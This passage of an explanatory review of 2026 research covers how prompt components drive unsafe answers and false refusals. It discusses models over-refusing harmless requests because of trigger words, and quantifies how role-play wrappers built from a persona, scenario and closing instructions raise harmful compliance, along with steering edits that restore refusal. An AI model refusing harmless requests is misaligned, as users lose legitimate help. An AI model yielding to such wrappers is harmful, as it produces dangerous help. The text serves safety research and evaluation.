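Reporting the interaction separately solves the problem. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of instructions for AI agents, discusses extensions of Shapley values for joint effects. One of these, the Harsanyi dividend, measures what a group of components adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. For the persona and scenario, it equals the interaction contrast of 31 points.

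The study itself tested all 32 combinations of five components and found 183 cases that violated diminishing returns, meaning that a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, as the persona does here. A search that adds whichever component helps most at each step can therefore miss the best combination.

Regression can describe the same rates without hiding anything. If P and S are 1 when the persona and scenario are present and 0 otherwise, then:

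failure rate (%) = 2 + 3P + 4S + 31PS

If the tester leaves out the last term, the best-fitting equation becomes −5.75 + 18.5P + 19.5S. It predicts an impossible failure rate of −5.75% for the plain request, and 32.25% instead of 40% for the full prompt.

In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) applied this approach to the question "3+2=". They placed one of seven instructions, or none, before the question and included or omitted each of ten worked examples, five of them wrong. They ran all 8,192 combinations (8 × 2¹⁰) on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The wrong examples worsened both models' performance, and the correct ones did not always improve it.

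The separate effects of the components explained 72% of the variation in the probability that Mistral-7B gave to the correct answer, and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers scored this probability directly, so random sampling of answers added no noise, and most of the remaining variation probably comes from combinations of components. Lauziere and colleagues also had to adjust the Shapley formula, because the standard version assumes that any components can appear together, and their prompts could contain only one instruction at a time. A safety test comparing several alternative personas would have the same problem.

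### Tracing failures through a conversation

In a long conversation, the text that leads to an unsafe answer may be several messages back. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) used neutral replacement to find that text. Their dataset, MTAG-Bench, has 4,167 conversations, most of them synthetic. Its main part contains 1,217 unsafe and 1,217 benign conversations, which average about nine user messages each.

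The team replaced one message, or a short span within one, and had the model answer again with the other user messages unchanged. A replacement message might ask for a summary of the discussion so far, and a replacement span might be a vague phrase such as "the general topic being discussed". A drop of at least 0.40 in a judge's unsafe score counted as strong evidence that the original text caused the failure, and a drop of 0.25 to 0.40 counted as weak evidence. The model ran without random sampling, and the team discarded any trial in which the model failed to reproduce the original conversation exactly.

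They made similar replacements in *negative-control spans*, which should have little to do with the failure. They kept a control only if the replacement changed the score by less than 0.15. This gives reliable examples of irrelevant text for training. But because the team selected the controls by their result, the controls can't be used to measure how often replacing irrelevant text changes the outcome by accident.

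In 632 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations (52%), replacing a single span produced strong evidence that it contributed to the failure. In 579 others (48%), no tested span met even the weaker evidence threshold. Some of those 579 may not have been unsafe. Two human annotators reviewed a test sample, and both confirmed a failure in 84.2% of the conversations with strong evidence but only 41.9% of those where no span met the weaker threshold. The sample still included 36 confirmed failures with no such span. In these, several spans may have acted together or substituted for one another, and the procedure tested only a few spans per conversation.

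Subramanian and colleagues then trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to find the responsible text without running all these replacements. They tested it by deleting the 15% of user words that it ranked highest and generating the later answers again. For comparison, they deleted the same number of words at random, or the words that looked riskiest according to a fixed vocabulary list. The table shows how many unsafe final answers became safe:

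| Words deleted | Original judge (99 conversations) | Independent judge (51 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by MTAG-Probe | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Chosen at random | 49.5% | 43.1% |
| Risky vocabulary | 33.5% | 39.9% |

Deleting random words made almost half of the answers safe, so removing part of a long conversation often prevents the failure, whichever words are removed. It is therefore fairer to judge MTAG-Probe by its advantage over random deletion, which is 35 points with the first judge and 41 with the second. Deleting risky vocabulary did no better than deleting random words, which suggests that the cause is usually elsewhere in the conversation.

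The two judges started from the same 182 test conversations but disagreed widely about which regenerated answers were unsafe in the first place. The test also deletes words, while the training labels came from replacing them with neutral text, so the two stages measure slightly different things.

A simpler approach is to ask a language model which messages were responsible, but this scored lower than MTAG-Probe on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly selected messages. MTAG-Probe reached 63.6, a separate safety judge 39.5, and the model that had given the unsafe answer 35.6. Much of the difference came from false alarms. In conversations with no labelled evidence, the model that had answered still named a message 99.3% of the time and the judge 94.7%, compared with 28.7% for MTAG-Probe.

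MTAG-Probe is also sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased the user messages, its F1 score for identifying the ones responsible for a failure fell from 61.9 to 46.9 on a slightly larger set of conversations. It attributes failures only to the user's text, so it can't trace a failure to an earlier model response or a retrieved document.

### Inferring causes from labelled features

Replacement experiments require many new runs. An alternative is to label the features of existing prompts and use an algorithm to infer which ones cause failures. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and ran them on seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They labelled 37 features, using fixed rules for some, such as length, and GPT-4o for others, such as tone. They then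 fitted a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second.

The features here vary only because the templates happen to differ, whereas in an experiment the tester changes a feature deliberately and keeps the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. If templates with a certain tone also tend to be long, the algorithm has to separate the two effects statistically. The 35,000 attempts help less than they might seem to, because they use only 100 different templates.

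To interpret the arrows as causes, a researcher has to make strong assumptions. Methods of this kind generally assume that:

- no unlabelled feature influences both a labelled feature and the outcome;
- effects never run in a circle;
- the labels are accurate;
- the data fit the algorithm's statistical model.

The first assumption is especially doubtful for jailbreaks, because someone who writes a skilful template probably makes many good choices at once, including some that the labels don't cover.

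Pan and colleagues also used prior knowledge to limit the graph to 628 of the 1,764 possible arrows (42 × 42, from 37 features and five types of response). The number of arrows in the resulting graph depended on the algorithm too. On the same data, two standard methods produced 174 and 381 arrows, and the team's own method produced 213. They consider theirs the best balance, but a moderate number of arrows is not evidence that the arrows are correct.

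As a check, the team shuffled the data to break the link between features and responses. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, so the graph depends on real patterns. But shuffling destroys ordinary correlations as well as causal effects, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

The team got more direct evidence by rewriting prompts to strengthen the features that the graph had identified as causes. Success rates on their own dataset rose by between 0.7 and 4.4 percentage points across four models. Adding a similar amount of meaningless padding had a smaller effect on the two models where they tried it, and slightly reduced success on one of them, which suggests that the rewriting did more than lengthen the prompts. To show that the graph had picked the right features, the team would also need to strengthen features that the graph had marked as irrelevant and find little or no increase.

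## Trigger words and matched requests

Even without a wrapper, a base request has several properties that could lead a model to refuse it: its topic, its wording, the act it asks for and any purpose it states. In most collections of prompts these vary together. A tester can separate them with matched pairs, in which two requests differ in only one property. The lock question gives a pair for each:

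| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | How do I open a pin-tumbler lock without its key? | How do I start a ride-on mower without its key? |
| Wording | How do I open a pin-tumbler lock without its key? | How do I crack a pin-tumbler lock without its key? |
| Act | Explain why a pin-tumbler lock can open without its key. | List the steps for opening a pin-tumbler lock without its key. |
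| Purpose | How do I open this lock? I'm shut out of my own shed. | How do I open this lock? My neighbour is away and I want his tools. |

XSTest's questions about killing a Python process and killing a person don't fit any single row because the topic and the harm both change, while "kill" stays the same. "Kill" may be a *trigger word*, one that makes refusal more likely even when the request is harmless. To measure the word's effect on refusal, a tester needs another pair, such as "kill a process" and "stop a process".

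### Changing the topic, purpose or act

To separate topic from harm, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) pairs each of ten sensitive topics with five levels of harm. A tester can compare mild and serious requests about weapons, or equally mild requests about weapons and privacy. The separation is weaker at the highest level of harm because every request there comes from AdvBench and so differs from the others in style as well as harm.

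Some published pairs are matched much more loosely. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes its harmful and harmless requests as "surface-matched", but one pair contrasts making a toxin at home with storing cleaning chemicals at home. The topic, the act and the alarming words all differ, so a model that answers only the second request could be responding to any of these differences.

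Changing only the purpose is easier. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives two motives, going camping and destroying evidence, for asking how to light a fire without matches. The purpose changes which answer is appropriate, as it does with the neighbour's lock.

A respectable purpose can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt attributed the request to a lawyer or a supreme court. The researchers then reworded these attributions and repeated the test on 200 requests about sexual matters. When the request was attributed to a lawyer, Llama refused 11 requests with one wording and 12 with the other, but Apertus refused 34 with the original wording and 57 with the paraphrase. Refusals were far higher with either wording than with no attribution. The claim of authority itself therefore increased refusals,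 although its wording also affected Apertus.

Changing the requested act had a much larger effect in an experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Jordan collected benchmark requests that a model refused on some attempts and not on others. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. For 265 of these, Jordan tested a rewritten version that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every attempt. Based on the original refusal rates, they would have answered only about 29 on every attempt if the rewriting had made no difference.

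The originals were harmless or controversial, so the result does not cover clearly harmful requests. The rewriting also changed some of the words, and Jordan did not test paraphrases that still asked for usable content, so we don't know how much the wording contributed.

### Changing only the wording

Wording can affect refusals even when no word is alarming. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked a model to recommend local providers, using several phrasings. The model never refused requests for a list, but when the requests were about doctors and nursing homes, it refused 64–84% of those for advice or for someone trustworthy. These phrasings arguably differ in more than wording, because advising a person whom to trust is a different act from listing names.

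Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tried to hold meaning constant on a larger scale in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from tests of false refusal. A paraphrase passed their check if its similarity to the original was at least 0.60, on a scale where identical texts score 1. That threshold is low enough that two requests for different things could pass if they shared a topic.

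Their results show why an overall refusal rate is not enough. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. But by the researchers' threshold, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were inconsistent with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure of inconsistency is indirect because it combines differences in word representations and predicted probabilities, and because the similar prompts need not be paraphrases of the refused one.

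### Scoring a whole vocabulary

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita scored the effect of individual words across almost an entire vocabulary, using eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They first looked for a change inside the model that different alarming words have in common. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each pairing a harm-related word with a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began its answer. Subtracting the state for the neutral word from the state for the harm-related word gives a shift, D, for each prompt p and word pair w:

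D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

μ is the average shift over all 2,304 combinations, and it gives the *direction* used in the rest of the study. A is the part specific to the prompt, B is the part specific to the word pair, and I is the interaction between them. In one model, Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the shifts and B for only 15%, so different harm-related words moved the model's state in much the same way.

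The team then tested whether the direction affects refusal or is only correlated with it. Adding 1.5 times μ to the internal state for an unaltered prompt raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount for a prompt with an added harm-related word lowered the rate by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of equal size changed it by at most 2 points.

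For the vocabulary scan, Zhang and colleagues appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse. A word's score is how far it moved the model's internal state along the direction, averaged over the prompts. A scan of this size is practical because the model does not have to write an answer. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, and words describing a literary or playful style scored lowest.

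The scores predicted refusals on new prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, the lowest-scoring words reduced refusal by 16.5 points and the highest-scoring words raised it by 36.7. In the other seven models, which had their own tables of scores, the gap in refusal between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring words was 32 to 71 points.

These effects are large, but an appended word can change the apparent request. When the team added ten high-scoring words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the refusal rate rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it was often refusing what it interpreted as a different request.

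A word's score also depends on the prompts used for the scan. A second scan, on 40 ordinary prompts that the model readily answered, ranked the words substantially differently. The rank correlation between the two scans was only 0.32, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th.

Replacing a word that already belongs to the request is a better test of wording. In harmless prompts that most of the models refused, the team replaced the highest-scoring word with a synonym. Refusal fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word with a score near zero. However, one independent language model classified only 33% of the edited prompts as still making the same request, and another classified only 53% that way. Among the edits that both classified as making the same request, refusal fell by 5 to 20 points, which is the study's best estimate of how much one word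 affects refusal when the meaning stays the same. In a similar test on harmful requests, refusal fell by 1 to 10 points.

### Triggers that models share

The models are sensitive to different but overlapping sets of words. Zhang and colleagues found 60 words that ranked in the top 1% (roughly 700 words) for all eight models. The other models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76, and rankings were most similar among the Qwen models.

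*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 25 models, found a similar pattern by another method. The researchers trained a small classifier for each model to predict which prompts it would refuse. They then found likely triggers using *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction. A language model wrote new harmless prompts around these tokens, producing OverBench, a collection of 450,000 prompts.

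Models from the same family often had similar triggers. Tokens related to theft and insults ranked highly across several families. The Qwen and Gemma models both reacted to "sneak" and to the word fragment "ians", while the Llama models had more varied triggers.

The attribution describes the small classifier, which may rely on different cues from the model it imitates. Pu and colleagues also divided each token's score by its frequency in English, so unusual words rise to the top. A token ten times rarer gets ten times the score for the same contribution. The fragment "ians" may rank high because it ends many names of nationalities and religious groups, and one of the two datasets used to train the classifiers consists of statements about such groups. To confirm that the suspected words cause refusals, a tester would need to replace them and query the original models.

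### How training can create trigger words

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain a lot of harmless language, which the model can learn to associate with refusing.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the harmful intent from training requests and keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 modified to remove most of its refusals initially refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When training gave most of the weight to ordinary examples, it still refused 71.4%.

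Training with 248 matched harmless examples, instead of about 22,000 general ones, cut refusals on a set of everyday prompts from 57.2% to 21.1%, but it also raised the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 1.4% to 8.0%. The training was unusually harsh. With the general examples, the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, so these results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in commercial models.

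The wording of the refusals matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided the usual training response into a standard refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of the problem. They trained four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the safety responses. The table gives results for two of the models:

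| Safety responses used in training | Safe XSTest questions answered (Llama / Mistral) | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 39% / 49% | 2% / 0% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% / 56% | 2% / 1% |
| Explanation only | 71% / 75% | 6% / 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% / 83% | 5% / 8% |

Removing the refusal sentence let the models answer many more safe questions but slightly increased harmful compliance. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, average harmful compliance hardly changed, going from 21% to 20% for Llama and from 16% to 15% for Mistral.

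Repetition seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the safe questions, down from 71%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. It answered 55% with 15 varied refusal sentences, and 60% with the standard sentence moved to the end of the response. A plausible reason is that the model easily learns to produce a fixed opening from a few superficial cues, and the rest of the response then tends to follow.

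Kim and Kim also tested whether refusal sentences can attach to particular words. They chose five risky words and, in each version of the training data, added the sentence only to responses to requests containing one of them. They then asked Llama 50 harmless questions containing each word:

| Word in the question | Answered, no refusal sentences in training | Answered, sentences attached to this word | Answered, sentences attached to another word |
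|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Each word's rate was lowest when the sentences were attached to that word. But with 50 questions per word, the drop for "kill" is only three answers. The rate for "money" fell to 42% even when the sentences were attached to other words, so only the remaining six points of its decline are specific to "money".

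Similarity between requests could explain such spillover. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another, and found that training on toxic prompts strongly affected responses to prompts that only seem toxic. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training.

### When meaning matters more

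Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful messages without the toxicity. The task is legitimate, but models refused it in about 3% to 32% of cases. These refusals don't seem to come from simple word triggers, since on one dataset only about 20% of the refused messages contained a swear word. Refused messages were about as long and as grammatically complex as the rest, but they tended to have higher toxicity scores. Messages about nationality were 1.63 times as common among refusals as in the data overall, and messages about religion were 1.49 times as common.

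This is good evidence against length and grammar as general explanations, but weaker evidence against particular words as one. The share of refused messages that contain swear words means little without the share among all messages. The toxicity scores come from a text classifier that may react to particular words, and the names of groups are also words. The messages were not matched pairs, so several features could differ between them at once.

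One of the study's results suggests that the form of the text does matter. When the team translated English messages into Chinese before asking GPT-4o mini to rewrite them, false refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. Imperfect translation may have softened some messages, and the model may be less sensitive to hate speech in Chinese.

Individual words and the meaning of a request both contribute to false refusals, and replacing a suspected word with a synonym can help distinguish the two. If the model then reliably answers the same request, the word was responsible. If it keeps refusing until the act or purpose changes, it is probably responding to what the user wants. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-4B refused about 93% of the selected harmless prompts before the substitution and 65% after it. Most refusals therefore did not depend on the replaced word, though other words may have contributed.

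Models also use context to interpret trigger words. Zhang and colleagues could use the model's position along the direction to separate safe from unsafe XSTest questions in which "kill" was the main trigger. An unsafe question scored higher than a safe one in 94% to 99.8% of possible pairings, depending on the model.

Simple trigger words may now matter less in the strongest models. The six production models Jordan tested in August 2026 answered nearly everything in the older false-refusal benchmarks. The harmless or controversial requests they still refused were mostly for usable content, where changing the act made a large difference.

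### What a matched pair must hold fixed

To test a trigger word, the versions of the prompt with and without it should have the same topic, act, purpose, level of detail and tone. The system prompt, model settings and division of unchanged text into tokens should also match. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) describes how dividing identical text into different tokens can alter refusals. A person or independent model should check that both versions ask for the same thing. Replacing a neutral word in the same prompt controls for the effect of editing itself.

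The pairs should include both harmful and harmless requests. These invented refusal rates show why:

| Request | Model that relies on trigger words | Model that relies on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an alarming word | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, in plain wording | 30% | 95% |
| Harmless, with an alarming word | 90% | 5% |
| Harmless, in plain wording | 3% | 3% |

The models would look equally safe on a benchmark containing only the first row. AdvBench and HarmBench come close to this, because they contain so many of the overtly alarming expressions that *Intent Laundering* identified. Adding the second row would show that the first model misses plainly worded harmful requests, provided that the rewording has not made them less harmful. A tester would still need the harmless requests to see whether a refusal depends on the harm.

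## Personas, scenarios and closing instructions

Trigger words and stated purposes are parts of the request, whereas a role-play wrapper changes only the text around it. In MLCommons' October 2026 results, role-play had the highest rate of unsafe answers of any attack category, but MLCommons tested each attack as a whole. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts of role-play wrappers separately.

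### Eight versions of each wrapper

The experiment used four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The researchers wrote four wrappers that each present the request as part of a professional or scholarly task, and divided each wrapper into three fixed segments. The persona segment contains the role and the assignment. The scenario segment introduces the request as part of a situation and puts the request in quotation marks. The closing instructions follow the request. In the lock example, the three segments would be the veteran locksmith, the evening class and the call for five numbered steps.

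Including or leaving out each of the three segments gives eight versions, from the plain request to the complete wrapper. The team used 257 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. With four wrappers and four models, the analysis covers 58,496 responses. The team handled the system message the same way in all eight versions. A language-model judge labelled each answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or "other".

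The full breakdown covers the first three models, with each model, benchmark and wrapper counting equally:

| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
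| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Added to a plain request, the persona raised harmful compliance by about 4 percentage points, the scenario by 5 and the closing instructions by 12.5. With all three, the compliance rate was 80.2%, more than double the rate of about 36% expected if their separate effects were additive. Adding the persona raised compliance by 31 points when the scenario was already present, by 24.5 when the closing instructions were, and by 14 when both were. Testing each part only on the plain request would therefore have underestimated the effects of all three.

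Shapley values attribute about 15 points of the 66.3-point increase to the persona, 24 to the scenario and 27 to the closing instructions. Removing one part at a time from the complete wrapper gives fairly similar figures here (14, 29 and 30 points).

Prompts with a persona and scenario were refused almost as often as prompts with a scenario and closing instructions (23.6% and 23.7%), but harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first and 65.8% for the second. Refusal rates alone would have hidden this difference. Without closing instructions, about a quarter of the answers neither refused nor gave harmful help, perhaps because nothing in the prompt specified what to produce.

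### How the parts depend on one another

For all four models together, Chowdhury and colleagues report three additions and two interactions. The last two columns show how far each result could move if the judge had mislabelled answers in the most damaging way possible:

| Change in harmful compliance | Estimate (points) | 95% interval | Bounds if "other" labels may be wrong | Bounds if uncertain labels may be wrong too |
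|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario added to closing instructions | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | 30.3 to 47.7 | 9.9 to 57.2 |
| Closing instructions added to scenario | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | 38.3 to 63.0 | 17.9 to 66.1 |
| Persona added to both | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | 3.1 to 26.0 | −26.5 to 46.3 |
| Scenario–closing interaction, no persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | 11.4 to 51.8 | −10.2 to 64.4 |
| Scenario–closing interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −41.8 to 12.4 | −76.3 to 53.5 |

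Without a persona, the scenario's effect was 35.0 percentage points larger with the closing instructions than without them. The interaction also appears when effects are measured as ratios. In the three-model breakdown, if the scenario and the closing instructions had each multiplied the plain rate by the same factor as they did alone, the two together would have produced a rate of about 37%, but the observed rate was 65.8%.

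With a persona, the interaction between the other two parts was negative, averaging −9.2 points across four models. This may reflect limited room for a further increase rather than the two parts working against each other, since adding either one to the persona already brings harmful compliance to about 50%. Qwen3-14B seems to account for most of the negative average. The interaction is about −3.5 points in the other three models, which implies roughly −26 for Qwen3-14B, whose complete wrappers reached 97.3% on AdvBench and 86.0% on HarmBench.

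The 95% intervals are narrow because they account only for the choice of requests and are calculated as if every label were correct. The judge marked 9,302 responses (16%) as uncertain, including 8,001 it had labelled as harmful compliance. If all the "other" and uncertain labels could be wrong, the two large effects would remain positive, but the persona's effect and both interactions could have either sign.

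Those bounds assume that every doubtful label errs in the direction that weakens the result most, which is very unlikely. Smaller systematic errors are more plausible. For instance, closing instructions change the form of an answer, and a judge might rate the same content as more substantial in one form than another. The team didn't have humans check a representative sample of the labels, so nobody knows how large such errors are. The effects of the scenario and the closing instructions are therefore much better established than the persona's extra 12.4 points.

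Combining techniques does not usually help this much. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 132 ordered pairs of rewritings on three older models, and most pairs did no better than a single rewriting.

### Different benchmarks and harmless requests

On AdvBench, the four models gave harmful help with at most 4.5% of plain requests and 86–97% of requests placed in a complete wrapper. On HarmBench, they did so with 14.5–35.4% of plain requests and 68–86% of wrapped ones. A substantial share of the HarmBench failures therefore didn't need a wrapper, unlike nearly all of those on AdvBench.

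A model can accept benign requests placed in a wrapper and still answer them badly. With one wrapper, used without its persona, Llama refused only 0.4% of 258 benign counterparts to AdvBench requests, but the judge found useful help in only 14.3% of the answers and repetition, incoherence or irrelevance in 57.4%. The judge also labelled 31.4% as harmful compliance, although none of the requests was harmful. It is unclear from the study whether the wrapper pulled the model towards unsafe content or the judge misread defensive material.

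Nobody outside the research team checked the benign counterparts. The team found two defective AdvBench pairs, including one whose "benign" request was still harmful. Excluding both pairs changed each result in the later tests of the models' internals by at most 0.81 points.

### The before-and-after comparison

The study's largest drops in refusal rate come from a separate comparison of plain requests with complete wrappers, on 520 AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests. Depending on the model and benchmark, the refusal rate was 41.0% to 99.4% for plain requests and 0% to 10.4% for wrapped requests, averaged over the four wrappers.

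In this comparison, the plain prompts for Llama and the two Qwen models included a short, generic system message and the wrapped prompts did not, so removing that message could explain some of the fall in refusals. Gemma's chat format does not accept system messages, so only the wrapper changed, and its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench.

The before-and-after comparison also labelled answers differently from the eight-version experiment. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, it used a fixed list of phrases to detect refusals. This method found refusals in 52.7% of Gemma's answers to plain AdvBench requests, while the language-model judge in the eight-version experiment found 98.8% on about half as many requests. The answers came from separate runs, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from the labelling. The eight-version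 experiment is better evidence of what the wrappers do.

### Recognising harm and refusing

When a wrapper turns a refusal into harmful help, the model may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. Researchers examine the model's internal states to tell which happened.

Much of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which computes a *refusal direction* by subtracting a model's average internal state over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues did much the same with neutral and harm-related words. Removing the refusal direction from the model's internal states makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

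That direction may not represent harm itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared internal states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the request. Harmful requests clustered together at the end of the request whether or not the model refused them, while requests at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model refused.

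Zhao and colleagues then appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's internal state for a harmless request along a harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no. A model can therefore move towards refusing a request without classifying it as harmful.

Chowdhury and colleagues used their matched requests to see what role-play does at each place:

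1. They selected pairs whose harmful request the model refused without a wrapper.
2. They recorded the internal states for the harmful and benign versions and subtracted the benign average from the harmful one. They calculated this *harmful–benign contrast* over the tokens of the request, and again over the markers that open the assistant's turn, where the answer begins.
3. They placed both versions in a wrapper and calculated the two contrasts again.
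4. They measured how much of each original contrast remained.

With r for the original contrast and δ for the contrast inside the wrapper, the score in the last step is:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. The table gives the range over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, measured in the last quarter of each model's layers:

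| Benchmark and place | Wrapper removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, at the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| AdvBench, where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, at the request | 0.79–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 |
| HarmBench, where the answer begins | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The models still distinguished harmful from benign requests while reading them, but much less of that distinction remained where the answer began. The researchers call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*. The score combines the size of the contrast between harmful and benign requests with its alignment to the original direction. For Llama on AdvBench, the contrast kept 99% of its size at the request, with an alignment (cosine) of 0.81, but only 29% where the answer began, with an alignment of 0.47.

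Part of the difference between the two places arises because these models process text from left to right, so closing instructions that come after the request cannot affect the internal states at the request. The comparison between reversed and retained refusals avoids this problem because both groups have the same wrappers. However, some of the retained groups are tiny. With one wrapper, only 4 of Llama's 457 refusals survived. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers dropped the smallest groups and used a single reference for both.

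The score also does not determine by itself whether a model refuses. On AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the answer was less than a third of its original strength even when the models still refused.

### Edits that restore refusal

To test whether these internal states affect behaviour, Chowdhury and colleagues changed them directly without changing the prompt. They first added the missing part of the contrast (r − δ) at the point where the answer begins. At the best settings, this brought refusal back to 100% for several combinations of model and wrapper. Removing the contrast from plain prompts reduced refusal. At the most extreme setting, 96.8% of previously refused requests were no longer refused.

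These figures are optimistic because the team built the edits, chose the best settings and measured the results on the same requests. The repair also did not work with every wrapper. In Qwen3, it raised refusal by 99.2 points with one wrapper and by 0.2 with another.

A stricter test targeted one component at a time. The team calculated the average difference that a component made to the internal states on one set of requests. On 258 other requests, it then cancelled that difference while the component stayed in the prompt. The table shows the results when both the scenario and the closing instructions were present without a persona, in percentage points:

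| Model | Scenario cancelled: harmful compliance | Scenario cancelled: benign requests refused | Closing instructions cancelled: harmful compliance | Closing instructions cancelled: benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

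Cancelling the scenario in Gemma greatly reduced harmful compliance, but the model then refused most benign requests as well. With one wrapper, about 82% of Gemma's answers to benign requests were incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant before the edit. Afterwards nearly all were refusals, but a refusal could still contain something useful, and the share of answers offering useful help rose from 9% to about 44%. Cancelling the closing instructions in Llama and Qwen2.5 interfered far less with benign requests, but it also prevented less harm.

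With a persona in the prompt, the same edits had less predictable effects. Cancelling the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 68.1 points in Gemma but made almost no difference in Qwen3. At least 230 of the 258 requests had also appeared in earlier analyses of Llama, and those analyses could have influenced what the team chose to examine.

In Llama, a more precise edit avoided most of the extra refusals. The team replaced the outputs of three *attention heads* in one layer with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing random groups of three heads had effects ranging from a 16-point increase in harmful compliance to a 37-point drop, and the group that produced the 37-point drop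 happened to include one of the selected heads. For the closing instructions, the most effective replacement was in a different kind of module and an earlier layer, and it lowered harmful compliance by 33.3 points.

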